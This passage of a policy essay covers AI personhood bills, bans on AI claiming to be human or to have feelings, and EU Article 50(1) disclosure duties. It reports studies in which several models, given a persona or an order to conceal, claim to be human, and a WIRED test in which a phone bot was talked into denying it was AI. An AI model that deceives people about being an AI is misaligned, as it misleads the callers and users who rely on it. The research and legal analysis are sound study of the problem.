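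Pope Leo XIV objected to AI personhood on philosophical and practical grounds at a meeting organised by the Pontifical Academy for Life on 30 October 2026. In *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita*, Leo XIV (2026) called machines tools and denied that they have experiences or feel joy or pain. He also said that granting them rights or legal personhood would risk obscuring human responsibility. People who suffered harm would have to confront "a faceless entity", in the official English text that Marcus (2026) reproduces in *Report from the Vatican*.

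The practical objection doesn't depend on the philosophical one, since there would be little point in suing a machine that had no money, even if it felt joy and pain. The philosophical objection isn't enough to exclude legal personhood, because companies are legal persons and don't feel joy or pain either. *Debunking Robot Rights Metaphysically, Ethically, and Legally* (Birhane, van Dijk and Pasquale, 2024) claims that machines are not the kind of thing that can be granted or denied rights, which raises a similar difficulty. The claim may well be true of moral rights, but lawmakers have already given legal rights to a river.

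Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) make the best case on the other side in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*. The group, mostly at Google DeepMind, describes personhood as a flexible bundle of obligations that societies confer for various reasons, especially to solve concrete problems of governance, and denies that it is a metaphysical property. Societies can therefore give an AI system only the parts of the bundle that are useful in a particular setting. For example, a state might require a trading agent to register and keep a deposit that a court could seize. Maritime law similarly lets a creditor bring a claim against a ship.

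Shawn Bayern, a law professor who spoke to Parham, also recommends considering one right at a time, because opening a bank account raises different issues from getting married. Su and Teo, in *Can AI Agents have Rights?*, likewise separate rights from sentience, and argue that rights for AI agents could be a counterweight to corporate power over AI systems.

The Pope is worried that people who suffer harm will lose the human defendant, while Leibo and colleagues' approach could add a defendant where there was none. These aims are compatible if the AI system is liable in addition to its owner. For example, if the patient were paid first from a deposit and the dental practice remained liable for the rest, nobody's responsibility would be hidden. But a liability shield like the one proposed in Delaware could leave the patient without a human defendant, as the Pope fears.

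Some critics also worry that AI rights would blur the line between humans and machines and so weaken human rights. Fasel's *Robot Rights without Human Frights* takes this worry seriously but traces the main threat to the common practice of basing an AI system's entitlements on its individual characteristics. Letting a trading agent hold a deposit because this is convenient for its creditors seems less threatening than giving it rights because it is intelligent.

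### The American bills

Many state legislators want to rule out AI personhood before anyone grants it. Parham counts 23 bills since 2022 on the rights AI systems could hold. One of the most detailed is the Missouri Senate's *Senate Bill No. 859*, sponsored by Mike Moon, which would declare AI systems "non-sentient entities" for all purposes under state law. No AI system could be a spouse or domestic partner, serve as a company's officer, director or manager, or own property. The owner or user would be responsible for harm the system caused, and developers could be liable for defects. Courts could hold a parent company accountable if it had deliberately left an AI subsidiary too poor to pay damages.

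Under this bill, Jane could remain a receptionist but couldn't become the practice manager. Its definition of AI covers any software that can simulate human-like functions such as problem solving, including by "rules-based logic", so it would probably include a chess program from the 1980s.

The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469*, which Representative Thaddeus Claggett introduced in 2025, has almost the same wording. Both bills define "emergent properties" but never use the term, which suggests they share a template. Ohio's version protects parent companies slightly more, since it presumes they aren't liable for a subsidiary's violations unless the person suing them proves one of three exceptions.

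Neither bill has become law. Didonna (2026) reports in *Bills would prohibit AI from being spouses, therapists and managers* that at a hearing in March 2026 the Missouri Chamber of Commerce complained that SB 859 was unclear and would deter investment. LegiList's *SB 859* lists no later action. Senator Joe Nicola's SB 1012, which has the same short title, passed the Missouri Senate on 6 May, but FastDemocracy records that a House committee voted it down six days later. Nicola told Parham that he would file a very similar bill for the session that begins in January.

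An Ohio committee heard supporters of HB 469 in October and November 2025, according to the Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 469* page. The bill was still pending in August 2026 while Claggett revised it. Oklahoma's House passed a personhood bill, but it stalled in the Senate, as the public broadcaster HPPR reported in *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026).

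Four states have enacted laws that deny AI systems legal personhood: Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023, Utah in 2024 and Tennessee in 2026. None of these laws declares AI systems non-sentient. The first three also cover other non-humans, such as animals and inanimate objects. Tennessee's law covers only machines, and excludes AI, algorithms, software, hardware and "any type of machine" from the definition of "person" in the state's code.

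According to LegiList's *SB 837*, the first version of Tennessee's bill would have defined a natural person as a living member of *Homo sapiens*, but the Senate replaced the whole text with the sentence about machines. The House approved the measure 93 to 2. The law firm Orrick gives its effective date as 23 April 2026, although its summary still describes the wider definitions that the Senate removed.

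Some of these laws and bills are as much about nature as about AI. In November 2024 voters in Everett, Washington, gave the Snohomish River legal rights. Three months later a state legislator responded with a bill to deny legal status to non-human things, including AI, weather and astronomical objects. Tony Rost, who runs an organisation called The Harder Problem, recounts this history in *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (The Regulatory Review, 2026). He argues that most of the states concerned never debated AI consciousness on its own terms.

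Nicola and Claggett have also both appealed to the belief that God created human beings. But the concern about accountability extends beyond them. James (2026) reports in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* that Adrielle Camuel, a Kentucky Democrat, proposed in September 2026 to stop anyone from using AI to avoid criminal liability.

The declarations of non-sentience have very little practical effect. Companies own property without feeling anything, and a state can refuse to recognise a marriage to a chatbot whether or not the chatbot has feelings. If Moon deleted that clause from SB 859, owners would still have to pay for the harm their systems caused. The legal effect of such a clause is also unclear. Ohio's bill provides that no AI system shall "be considered to possess consciousness", but does not specify who must not consider it conscious. *Ohio House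 Bill 469*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, also raises the question of whether the phrase refers to something specific in Ohio law.

Rost worries that the laws might still make officials and scientists avoid research on the subject. In 1996 the US Congress barred a public health agency from using funds to promote gun control. It did not ban research on gun violence, but Rost says that funding for such research fell by 96%. He admits that the comparison is loose, because the state bills don't restrict research money. His other objection is stronger. None of the laws or bills has an expiry date or a procedure for scientific review, and he suggests that legislators should have to renew them after ten years. A legislature can always repeal a law, but it may be slow to do so, as Britain was when it took three decades to repeal its red flag law for early motor vehicles.

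### Claiming to be human and claiming to feel

An impersonation ban needs only the concept of a human being. To enforce it against Jane, a court has to establish that software answered the phone and that it claimed or implied that it was human. The operator's records should prove the first point, and nobody has to explain what consciousness is. The rule would work the same way if engineers gave Jane feelings, because a machine with feelings still wouldn't be a human being. Some cases are borderline, such as a receptionist who reads out lines that software writes for her, but deciding them requires working out who is speaking, not what anyone feels.

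Some rules go further. New York legislators, for example, wrote a phrase covering claims that a system is "human, alive, or experiences human emotions". A legislature can define "alive" without a theory of mind. Tennessee's original bill described life as a condition that distinguishes animals from inorganic matter, with features such as growth and reproduction. Jane clearly isn't alive in that sense. But a lonely user who asks Jane whether it is alive probably isn't asking about biology. If the user wants to know whether Jane has experiences, "alive" is as hard to apply as "sentient".

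"Emotion" is ambiguous too. In April 2026, as Rost recounts, researchers at the AI company Anthropic reported finding emotion-like representations inside a model that influenced its behaviour. They cautioned that this didn't show whether language models feel anything. Jane may have emotions if an emotion is just an internal state that makes a system behave warmly or fearfully. But if an emotion has to be an experience, there is no accepted test for it in a machine, and a legislature would need a theory of mind to know whether "I missed you yesterday" is false.

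Scientists have no agreed theory of inner experience. Rost cites a survey in which 582 AI researchers gave a median chance of 25% to 30% that AI systems will have some form of it within a decade. These estimates are opinions rather than measurements of the systems, but they show much less agreement than the legal definition of death has behind it.

However, a legislature can forbid a claim without deciding that it is false. American advertisers generally need evidence for factual claims about their products before publishing them. A company that sells pills for baldness can't defend itself by pointing out that nobody has proved the pills useless. Operators have no good evidence that their companions miss anyone, and they profit when users believe it. A legislature could therefore forbid an operator to have Jane claim feelings, because the operator can't support the claim. Jane could still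 say that nobody knows for certain whether AI systems feel anything.

This argument justifies a ban on claiming feelings, but not a duty to deny them. "I have no feelings" is also a claim about an unsettled question. Jane may be much more likely to lack feelings than to have them, but a law requiring Jane to deny having them would go beyond the evidence.

### If the denial were false

The bills in Missouri and Ohio would not require a chatbot to say anything about itself. A ban on claiming emotions could still lead to denials, because "I have no feelings" is the safest answer for a developer who fears a fine. Suppose a later version of Jane does feel distress when callers abuse it, and a law requires it to tell anyone who asks that it feels nothing. Jane would then have to deceive the people the law was meant to protect, and a caller who would have apologised might continue the abuse. Requiring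 Jane to say "I am not human" carries no such risk, because the statement would be true whatever Jane felt.

A required denial would also spoil a possible source of evidence. DeTure (2026) argues in *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off*, co-written with the AI model Claude, that developers' training has already done much of this damage. DeTure analysed 4,595 conversations with 115 models. Each model chose a creative-writing prompt for its own enjoyment, responded to it, and then answered a survey about what the activity had been like. The models denied having preferences in 11.4% of conversations and denied experience in the survey in 18%. Rates varied widely between models. GPT-5.1 denied preferences in 5% of conversations and experience in 85%, while most models rarely denied either.

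DeTure calls such denials trained misrepresentation. But picking a writing prompt on request does not show that a model enjoys anything, and a model's refusal to describe what its thinking is like may be accurate. The results show that the answers vary with the model and the question, which is a reason to distrust all of them.

Kaiser and Enderby looked for signs in models' internal activity that their denials of being conscious are untruthful. For eight openly available models, they trained simple classifiers to read from this activity whether a model treated the true answer to a question as yes or no. Some of the training questions came with orders to give a fixed answer regardless of the truth, so that the classifiers could learn to separate what a model said from what it seemed to treat as true. When the researchers then asked the models whether they were conscious, the models consistently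 answered no, and the classifiers gave no clear evidence that this was untruthful.

In contrast, earlier experiments by Berg and colleagues, which Kaiser and Enderby describe, found that suppressing features linked to deception and role play inside one model made it more likely to claim consciousness. In any case, a model could sincerely represent itself as unconscious and be wrong, because it learned what to believe about itself from text and training. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) concludes that when developers have trained a model to make a statement about its experience, the statement isn't evidence about that experience. This seems right, and it applies equally to a companion trained to say "I love you".

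DeTure also fears that a model which learns to misreport its own states will become less honest about other things. The main support comes from experiments in which researchers trained GPT-4o to write insecure code and it then gave harmful answers on about 20% of unrelated tasks. Nobody has shown that training a model to deny consciousness has a similar effect. If Kaiser and Enderby are right that models represent their denials as true, this training may not teach them to lie. The risk would be greater for a system that had experiences, could detect them and had to deny them.

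That system would also have its own grounds for complaint, because the law would prevent it from reporting its suffering. If people relied on what AI systems said when deciding whether to protect them, the compelled denial would help hide the reason for protection. But users are harmed when companies invent feelings for their products. That harm doesn't depend on any future discovery, and today's operators have an obvious motive to invent such feelings.

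Banning unsupported claims of feeling, while letting Jane admit uncertainty, would protect users without requiring Jane to say something that might be false. Legislators would still have to revisit the ban if the evidence changed. Rost points to the United Kingdom, where a standing committee advises Parliament on animal sentience as the science develops. A similar committee could review what AI systems may say about their feelings. The rule against claiming to be human could stay the same.

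## The duty to tell people they are talking to an AI system

An AI system can obey a rule against claiming to be human without disclosing that it is an AI. Jane, the AI receptionist at a dental practice, can answer the phone, book a filling and make small talk without claiming to be human. A disclosure duty closes this gap by making someone responsible for telling the patient that Jane is an AI system. California enacted a version in 2018 that applies to very few conversations, while the European Union's version, in force since 2 August 2026, applies to most.

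### California's BOT Act

The BOT Act took effect on 1 July 2019, according to the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1001* (2018). Its main rule is a single long sentence in the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 17941*. To break it, someone must do all of the following:

1. use a bot to communicate with a person in California online;
2. intend to mislead that person about the bot's artificial identity;
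3. do so in order to knowingly deceive the person about the content of the communication;
4. aim to encourage a purchase or sale, or to influence a vote.

Anyone who clearly and conspicuously discloses the bot is safe.

Suppose the practice moves Jane to a chat window on its website and has it recommend tooth whitening, hoping that patients will take Jane for a woman. If Jane describes the price and likely results accurately, the practice has misled patients about who is talking but arguably not about what they are buying, so the condition about content may not be met. The case changes if Jane adds, "I had mine done last spring," because that is false content meant to sell a treatment.

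The Act probably does not cover Jane on the telephone, since "online" means a public-facing website or application. It also does not cover a bot that befriends lonely people without selling them anything. Schwartz (2019), a lawyer writing soon after the Act passed, noted that, for the same reason, it hardly affects public-service bots. The Act gives deceived customers no right to sue under it, although Mondaq suggested that they might try California's general unfair competition law.

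In 2025 Assembly Member Lori Wilson tried to widen the Act with AB 410. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 410 (Wilson)* describes an amended version that would have required anyone using a bot that a reasonable person could take for a human to ensure that it disclosed its nature at the start, answered truthfully when asked, and didn't try to mislead anyone about it. The bill would not have required proof of an intention to deceive or to sell.

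The confusion between human beings and legal persons caused problems for the bill. The BOT Act defines a bot as an automated account whose posts are not "the result of a person", and it also defines "person" to include corporations. A company could therefore argue, absurdly, that its bot's posts are the result of a person, namely the company. Wilson proposed adding accounts whose posts come from generative AI to the definition of a bot. The campaign group Oakland Privacy objected that listing these separately implied that generative AI might already count as a person. The amended text used "human being" instead of "person", which solves both problems.

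The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected to the bill on free speech grounds. A committee held the bill back on 29 August 2025, according to the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 410* (2025), so it did not widen the BOT Act.

### What Article 50(1) covers

If an AI system interacts directly with people, Article 50(1) of the EU's AI Act requires its provider to design it so that those people learn they are dealing with an AI system. A provider can break this rule without intending to mislead anyone, sell anything or win votes. Jane's provider would break it just by forgetting to build in an announcement.

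The fullest explanation of the duty is the European Commission's *Annex to the Communication to the Commission* (2026), which contains the guidelines of 20 July 2026. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. On that date the Commission had approved only their content, and its *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026) postponed formal adoption until translations were ready. The Commission's web page *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), last updated on 5 November, describes them as adopted.

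The duty falls on the provider, the business that develops a system or markets it under its own name. If the dental practice rents Jane from a software company, that company must build in the announcement and make sure it works for every practice that rents the system. The practice, as the deployer, has no duty of its own under Article 50(1). It would become a provider if it built Jane in-house, or modified someone else's system and put the result into service under its own name. The Commission's example of a modification is new training data, so it is unclear whether writing a persona into a system prompt would count as one.

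The duty applies only if Jane is (1) an AI system (2) intended to interact (3) directly (4) with natural persons. The Commission treats these as four separate elements, each of which excludes some cases.

Article 50(1) doesn't cover every machine that people mistake for a human, because it applies only to AI systems. Out-of-office emails and programs that pick quick answers by fixed rules are not AI systems. ELIZA probably wouldn't be covered either, for the same reason, even though some of Jones and Bergen's interrogators picked it as the human.

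Interaction means a two-way exchange in which the system responds to what the person says or does. A single question and answer is enough, and the AI system may start the conversation. Chatbots, voice assistants, humanoid robots, AI companions and social media bots all interact in this sense, but spam filters and gates that recognise faces don't.

The exchange must also be direct, which excludes recommendation systems, translation tools, and human staff who use AI to help them write.

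Finally, the duty applies only when the system interacts with natural persons, meaning human beings and not companies or other machines. It does not cover two programs that exchange data in the background. Toby Walsh's proposal was wider on this point, since it also covered interactions between machines.

There is also an exclusion for scientific research. The Commission gives the example of a study of whether people can distinguish AI systems from humans in spoken conversation, which would be pointless if participants had to be told when they were talking to an AI system. The exclusion ends once anyone uses the same system for another purpose.

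### A human who sends what an AI wrote

Suppose the practice also employs a human receptionist, Maria, who answers its email. An AI system drafts each reply, and Maria reads it, corrects the appointment time and sends it under her own name. Article 50(1) doesn't require her to mention the AI system, because the patient is corresponding with Maria.

The patient correctly believes that a human is handling the message, but may be wrong about who thought of the kind sentence about last month's wisdom tooth. A disclosure duty for AI systems that talk to people doesn't address that mistake. It also doesn't cover a romance fraudster who pastes in love letters written by a chatbot, although fraud law does.

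The European Commission has tried to stop businesses from using a token human to escape the duty. Humans must have "properly reviewed and sent" the messages, and they must be the ones the patient is mainly dealing with. An employee's ability to step in isn't enough. If Maria has forty drafts waiting and presses "send all", the practice's emails should carry a disclosure. If she glances at each draft for three seconds, it is less clear whether they should.

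The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* describes a stricter kind of review, but for a different duty, labelling published text on matters of public interest. The reviewer must deliberately examine the substance, and checking the spelling doesn't count. A regulator could reasonably ask the same of Maria, especially if a draft contains medical advice.

California legislators have drawn a similar line. The amended AB 410 applied only to bots that communicate autonomously, and the state's rule on AI-written messages to patients exempts those that a licensed health professional has read or reviewed.

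### What counts as telling someone

Providers can choose how to inform people, as long as the information is noticeable, understandable and easy to tell apart from everything around it. The table applies the European Commission's examples to Jane.

| What the patient sees or hears | Enough on its own? |
|---|---|
| Jane opens the call with "This is an AI-powered assistant" | Usually |
| A prominent banner in the chat window: "You are interacting with an AI system" | Usually |
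| A distinctive tone before Jane speaks | No |
| "I'm Jane, your assistant" | No |
| "Services on this website use AI" | No |
| "This system uses LLMs" | No |
| A sentence in the terms and conditions | No |
| A watermark that only software can detect | No |

Calling Jane an "assistant" doesn't tell patients that it is an AI system, because many assistants are human. The notice about the website doesn't make clear whether AI answers the messages or only sorts the search results. A patient who has never heard of LLMs, the language models behind chatbots, will learn nothing from the abbreviation.

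Under Article 50(1), Jane can keep its name, voice and brisk manner after clearly announcing that it is an AI system. However, the provider must take account of children, elderly people and people with disabilities if they are likely to use the system, as they certainly are at a dental practice. A notice for children must be one they can understand.

People must receive the information no later than their first interaction with the system. The guidelines are less clear about repeat calls from the same patient. One passage says that a single prominent notice before a particular person's first interaction will usually be enough, but another says that the information should appear at least once at the start of each session. If a patient heard the announcement in March and calls again in June, the first passage suggests that Jane may skip it, but the second suggests otherwise. A cautious provider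 will have Jane repeat the announcement, which takes about two seconds.

Some situations are likely to need reminders during the conversation too. The Commission mentions vulnerable users, advice on health, money or the law, and companions to which people may become attached. It sets no interval for reminders, whereas some laws on AI companions require them after a fixed number of hours. It also warns against "banner blindness", the habit of ignoring notices that appear too often. If a user gradually forgets that their companion Jane is an AI system, the guidelines require more than the notice at sign-up, but the provider has to decide how much more.

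Providers must also make sure the system identifies itself as AI whenever someone asks what it is and, more unusually, whenever the conversation suggests that someone is probably confused. If a patient asks, "Have you had your lunch yet, love?", Jane should explain that it is an AI system, even though the patient hasn't asked whether it is one. The second requirement matters because people often don't ask, as *RealityTest* found.

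Recognising that a user is confused about whether they are talking to an AI system is much harder than playing an announcement. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection thought that an introduction would be simple to program, because it can come before the user has typed anything. Later answers are less predictable. The committee described a 2024 test in which the magazine *WIRED* tried a Bland AI phone bot in a mock call from a dermatology office. The bot had instructions to disclose that it was AI, but the testers easily got it to claim that it was human.

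The duty to answer may also be legally weaker than the duty to announce. Article 50(1) requires providers to inform people but doesn't mention questions or signs of confusion, so the duty to answer depends on the Commission's reading. That reading is sensible, because a patient who has just heard Jane deny being an AI system has not been properly informed, but a court could reject it.

### When the AI is obvious

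Article 50(1) has an exception for interactions in which it is obvious that the system is an AI, and another for some police systems. The provider has to show that it would be obvious to someone "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect". The phrase comes from EU consumer law, where it describes the average consumer.

Under the European Commission's approach, the provider defines this imaginary person in two steps. It first works out who is likely to meet the system, including people outside its intended audience. It then asks how informed and careful an average member of that group would be, considering factors such as age, language and experience with AI. After that, it asks whether the AI would be obvious to that person. A robotic voice makes it more obvious, and a photograph of a smiling woman beside the chat window makes it less so.

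The Commission gives two main reasons for reading the exception narrowly. Each use of it deprives people of information the law would otherwise guarantee them. AI systems are also becoming harder to recognise, and someone who knows that chatbots exist may still not notice one. The exception should therefore apply only where there is "almost no doubt left". Jones and Bergen's results support this caution, since even people who were looking for a machine often failed to spot it.

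The Commission considers it obvious that users are dealing with AI when a coding assistant is available only to professional software developers, who have no reason to expect a human and can easily recognise its suggestions as machine output. Its other examples are a diagnostic tool for trained doctors, an AI system built into a household appliance, and the characters in a single-player video game that no other human can join. The game example suggests how the test might apply to the poker players Walsh worried about. Humans can join an online table, so a poker program would have to disclose that it is AI.

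Article 50(1) covers helpdesk chatbots, realistic avatars in virtual reality, and a robotic pet that looks and behaves much like a living animal. Nobody would mistake the pet for a human, so the article is wider than a rule against passing as human. Its purpose is to make people aware that they are dealing with AI, whether they would otherwise think it was a person or an animal. AB 410 was narrower, because its definition would have excluded a bot that nobody could mistake for a human, such as a cartoon character.

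The test depends less on the average person than its name suggests. The Commission says that a provider can't rely on the exception if the public has access to the system and that public includes vulnerable people for whom the AI is less obvious. If a bank's chatbot serves a thousand customers a day and 20 of them have dementia, those 20 barely change the average, but in practice the bank has to ask what its most easily confused customers would notice.

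This makes the exception almost useless for products aimed at the general public. Most people who open a chatbot's own website know they will be talking to an AI system, but the provider should still tell them. An unnecessary label does little harm compared with leaving a confused person uninformed, so the strictness seems justified, at least for a notice at the start. The argument is weaker for repeated notices, because people learn to ignore them.

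Even where the exception applies, EU consumer law may separately require disclosure. A business that sells a subscription to an AI companion may have to mention the AI before the customer signs up, because the AI is a main characteristic of the service.

### An AI agent phones a restaurant

Suppose Lena, who lives in Berlin, asks an AI agent on her phone to book a table at a restaurant. The agent calls the restaurant and a waiter answers. He hasn't chosen to use an AI system, and he has no screen on which to read a label. The hair salon employee in Google's 2018 demonstration of Duplex was in the same position.

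Article 50(1) covers anyone who interacts directly with the system, not just the customer who uses it, so it protects the waiter even though he is working for a business. The European Commission lists making bookings among the tasks in which agents may deal with other people. The agent must disclose that it is an AI system and whom it is acting for by the start of the conversation. "Hello, I'm an AI system calling for Lena Vogt, who would like a table for four on Friday" would do both.

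The agent's developer can't know in advance that Lena will use it to contact this restaurant, or whether a human will pick up. The Commission therefore wants disclosure built into the agent's basic design, so that it identifies itself as an AI wherever it is reasonably likely to meet a human. If the restaurant has its own AI receptionist, neither system strictly needs to identify itself. But Lena's agent may be unable to tell, so it should identify itself anyway. If the restaurant's system then passes the call to the waiter, the agent should identify itself again, because he is new to the conversation.

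The agent also has a duty to make clear to Lena that it is an AI system at key steps, such as when it asks her to approve the booking or reports back. This includes cases where it has relied on another AI system. If the restaurant's machine offered eight o'clock, Lena may want to know that no human has confirmed the time.

By naming Lena, the agent lets the waiter know whom to hold responsible if it books five restaurants and cancels four, which the words "I'm an AI system" cannot do. California has a similar rule for automatic dialling machines that play recorded messages. Before the message plays, a live person must name the business, ask whether the recipient wants to hear the message, and mention any artificial voice in it.

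However, a human caller can often ask a question anonymously. If Lena wanted the agent to ask a clinic about the price of an abortion, she might not want it to give her name, and the clinic wouldn't need it. The guidelines contain no exception for such calls. Article 50(1) requires only that people learn they are dealing with an AI system, so a court might find that this part of the guidelines goes beyond the law. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *What the EU's final AI transparency guidelines mean for providers and deployers* (2026) highlights the wording on agents among the important points in the final version.

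The waiter also has no way to check what he hears. The Commission suggests that agents could prove whom they represent with electronic credentials stored in the EU's digital identity wallets. This could work for an email or a contract between businesses, but it is of little use to a waiter answering the phone.

The rule also might not stop someone determined to deceive the waiter. Article 50 applies to open-source systems, so a developer who releases a complete agent has to build in disclosure. But Lena could remove the disclosure from her own copy. Using the agent doesn't by itself make her a provider, and the AI Act places no deployer duties on people who use AI for purely personal purposes. The waiter would then have to rely on other laws.

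### Fines and regulators

A provider that breaks Article 50 faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €300 million. For small and medium-sized businesses the lower figure applies, so a start-up that sells AI receptionists and turns over €2 million could pay at most €60,000. Unlike California's law, Article 50 can be broken unintentionally, but regulators can consider whether a breach was deliberate when they set the fine.

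National authorities do most of the enforcement. The EU's AI Office handles systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model and systems integrated into the largest platforms and search engines. A complaint about a major developer's own chatbot would usually go to the AI Office. If the software company had built Jane on another company's model, a complaint about Jane would go to a national authority.

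Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach has the right to complain, but four days after the duty took effect, Denmark still hadn't appointed a national supervisor to receive complaints, as B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reported. Businesses also had little time to prepare. The law firm Stephenson Harwood points out in its *EU AI Act Update* that the guidelines appeared less than two weeks before the rules applied and that many companies would have to reconsider earlier compliance decisions. Providers of existing systems got until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable marks to AI-generated content, but they got no extra time to start telling people that they were talking to an AI system.

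### The bill in the US Congress

H.R. 7757, the Kids Internet and Digital Safety Act, could create a federal disclosure duty in the United States. The House of Representatives passed it on 29 June 2026 by 267 votes to 117, according to the law firm Pillsbury. One part of the bill deals with chatbots, but most of it concerns other dangers to children online, such as contact with strangers in video games.

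The bill text prepared for the vote (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would require a chatbot provider to tell users under 17 that the chatbot is "an artificial intelligence system and not a natural person". The provider would have to do this at the start of the first interaction and again whenever the user asks whether the chatbot is an AI system. As in Europe, nobody would have to prove an intention to deceive. Unlike the Commission's duty to answer, the duty to answer here is in the bill itself, but it doesn't cover confused users who haven't asked.

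The duty applies only if the provider knows, or should have known, that the user is a minor. It would not cover an adult with dementia. A provider that is unsure of its users' ages could comply by telling everyone that they are talking to an AI system, so the bill might benefit some adults indirectly.

Jane would probably be exempt even when talking to a 12-year-old about braces. The bill doesn't treat a business as a chatbot provider merely because its website or other online service includes a chat function incidental to its main purpose, and a dental practice's main purpose is dental care. The exemption makes sense if the main danger is children spending their evenings with an AI companion, but it means the bill doesn't cover the customer-service conversations in which people most often report being unsure what they are talking to.

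States could still pass stricter rules, because the bill would override only state laws that conflict with it and expressly allows greater protection for minors. This matters because state legislators have introduced nearly 100 chatbot bills in a single year, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026).

The bill's prospects in the Senate looked poor from the start. The Office of Representative Lieu's *Kids’ safety package wins House approval* (2026) called its chances of passing both chambers "dim". One reason, according to EDUCAUSE's *House Passes Kids Internet and Digital Safety Act*, is that the House left out a contested "duty of care". Several senators have called the House package "toothless", and a Senate committee has since advanced four proposals of its own, some on AI chatbots, according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety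 Legislation Clears Panel*.

Senators have introduced several rival bills on chatbots. In June, John Curtis, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, announced the SAFE KIDS Act, which aims for safety, privacy and more control for parents, according to Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026). Another bill is the CHATBOT Act. Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, Mullin (2026) criticised it in *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family* for imposing the same approach on all parents. Like the House bill, both concentrate on children, so the federal debate has moved away from Dennett's and Harari's worry about the deception of adults.

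## Whether AI systems admit what they are, and who answers when they do not

Under both the EU guidelines and the House bill, a chatbot should disclose that it is an AI when a user asks. Whether it does depends on the model, the operator's instructions and the exact wording of the question.

### What a persona does to the answer

In March 2026, Gausen and colleagues, most of them at the UK's AI Security Institute, asked six models in text whether they were AI: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3.3, DeepSeek's V3, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, Alibaba's Qwen3 Next, and EVI from the voice company Hume. They worded the question in 20 ways, from "Are you a human?" to "Is this dialogue with a human-like algorithm?" They combined each wording with 35 system prompts and ran every combination ten times, which gave 7,000 answers per model. GPT-4o and EVI also accept speech, so the researchers had six synthetic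 voices read them the questions, which raised the number of cases to 42,000.

Five of the system prompts described a plain assistant. The other 30 gave the model one of five human characters, described either briefly or in about 200 words. Some of these prompts contained only the description, some also instructed the model to stay in character, and some instructed it to conceal that it was an AI.

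GPT-4o then graded the answers as clear disclosure, ambiguous, or a claim to be human. Only clear disclosure counted as a success, so a reply that called the question "kinda deep" failed, as did a claim to be "just a regular guy". Two of the researchers also graded 200 answers and disagreed with GPT-4o on two of them.

As plain assistants, most of the models disclosed that they were AI almost every time, though EVI did so much less often. When given a persona, most of the text models disclosed it less than half the time, even though the prompt didn't mention hiding anything. Longer persona descriptions generally made disclosure even rarer. When the operator told the models to conceal what they were, every text model disclosed it in fewer than 1.5% of answers.

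The result for simple personas is the most worrying for honest businesses. A dental practice that writes "You are Jane, the receptionist" hasn't asked its AI system to lie, but the system may still tell a patient that it is human. Gausen and colleagues added a standing instruction to disclose when asked. This increased disclosure for some models in some conditions, but when the prompt also told the system to conceal that it was an AI, the disclosure rate stayed below 25% and was often zero.

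### Newer models and more natural questions

The experiment used only English questions, with no conversation before them. *RealityTest*, a later study by some of the same researchers, used questions that people had written or spoken in five languages. It gave each model a role, such as a bank's customer-service agent, without any instruction about identity. The table shows how often 17 models clearly disclosed in text that they were AI when asked directly.

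| Developer | Share of answers with clear disclosure |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Haiku 4.5: 92%; Claude Opus 4.6: 66%; Claude Sonnet 4: 52% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.1: 86%; o4-mini: 28%; GPT-4o: 13% |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2: 55% |
| Mistral | Voxtral Small: 54%; Mistral Large: 8% |
| xAI | Grok 4: 41% |
| Google | Gemma 4: 31%; Gemini 3.1 Pro: 31%; Gemini 3 Flash: 23%; Gemini 2.5 Pro: 13% |
| DeepSeek | R1: 23%; V3: 15% |
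| Meta | Llama 3.3: 13% |

OpenAI's results suggest that developers can improve disclosure a lot, but they also show that knowing which company made a model does not reliably predict how it behaves. Six models that accept speech disclosed that they were AI between 10% and 57% of the time.

The wording of the question explained more of the variation in disclosure than the choice of model did (26% against 18% in text, and 37% against 10% in speech). Even Claude Haiku 4.5 disclosed that it was an AI only about 40% of the time in response to the least effective wordings. In text, the models disclosed in 61% of answers when they played companions and 40% in customer service, but in only 23% in financial scams and 17% in dating, where deception is likely to do the most harm. People were also less likely to ask directly in those two settings, perhaps because the question would insult a real match.

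The researchers then told the three best models in text and the three best in speech to conceal that they were AI. Disclosure rates fell to between 3% and 27%, so it can be just as easy to stop newer models from disclosing what they are. Longer conversations made disclosure more likely in some cases and less likely in others, with no general pattern.

*EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models, including four released in September 2026, on a more demanding standard: whether a model volunteers that it is an AI when a user seems to be treating it as a real person. The test used 969 opening messages, about a third of them taken from real ChatGPT conversations and the rest rewritten from such conversations. On average, the models failed to disclose in 63% of the relevant checks. Grok-4.7 and GPT-6-Astra, which had the best overall scores for social behaviour, still failed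 in 53% and 59%. Claude Opus 5.5 did 16 percentage points worse than Claude Opus 4.7. Of the nine behaviours measured, disclosure improved least in the September models.

These failure rates are higher than they would be in ordinary chats, because the researchers kept only messages on which at least one of three older models had behaved badly. The study doesn't show how the September models respond to a direct question. But it suggests that providers will struggle to meet the European Commission's expectation that systems correct users who seem confused.

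### "Are you human?" and "Are you my girlfriend?"

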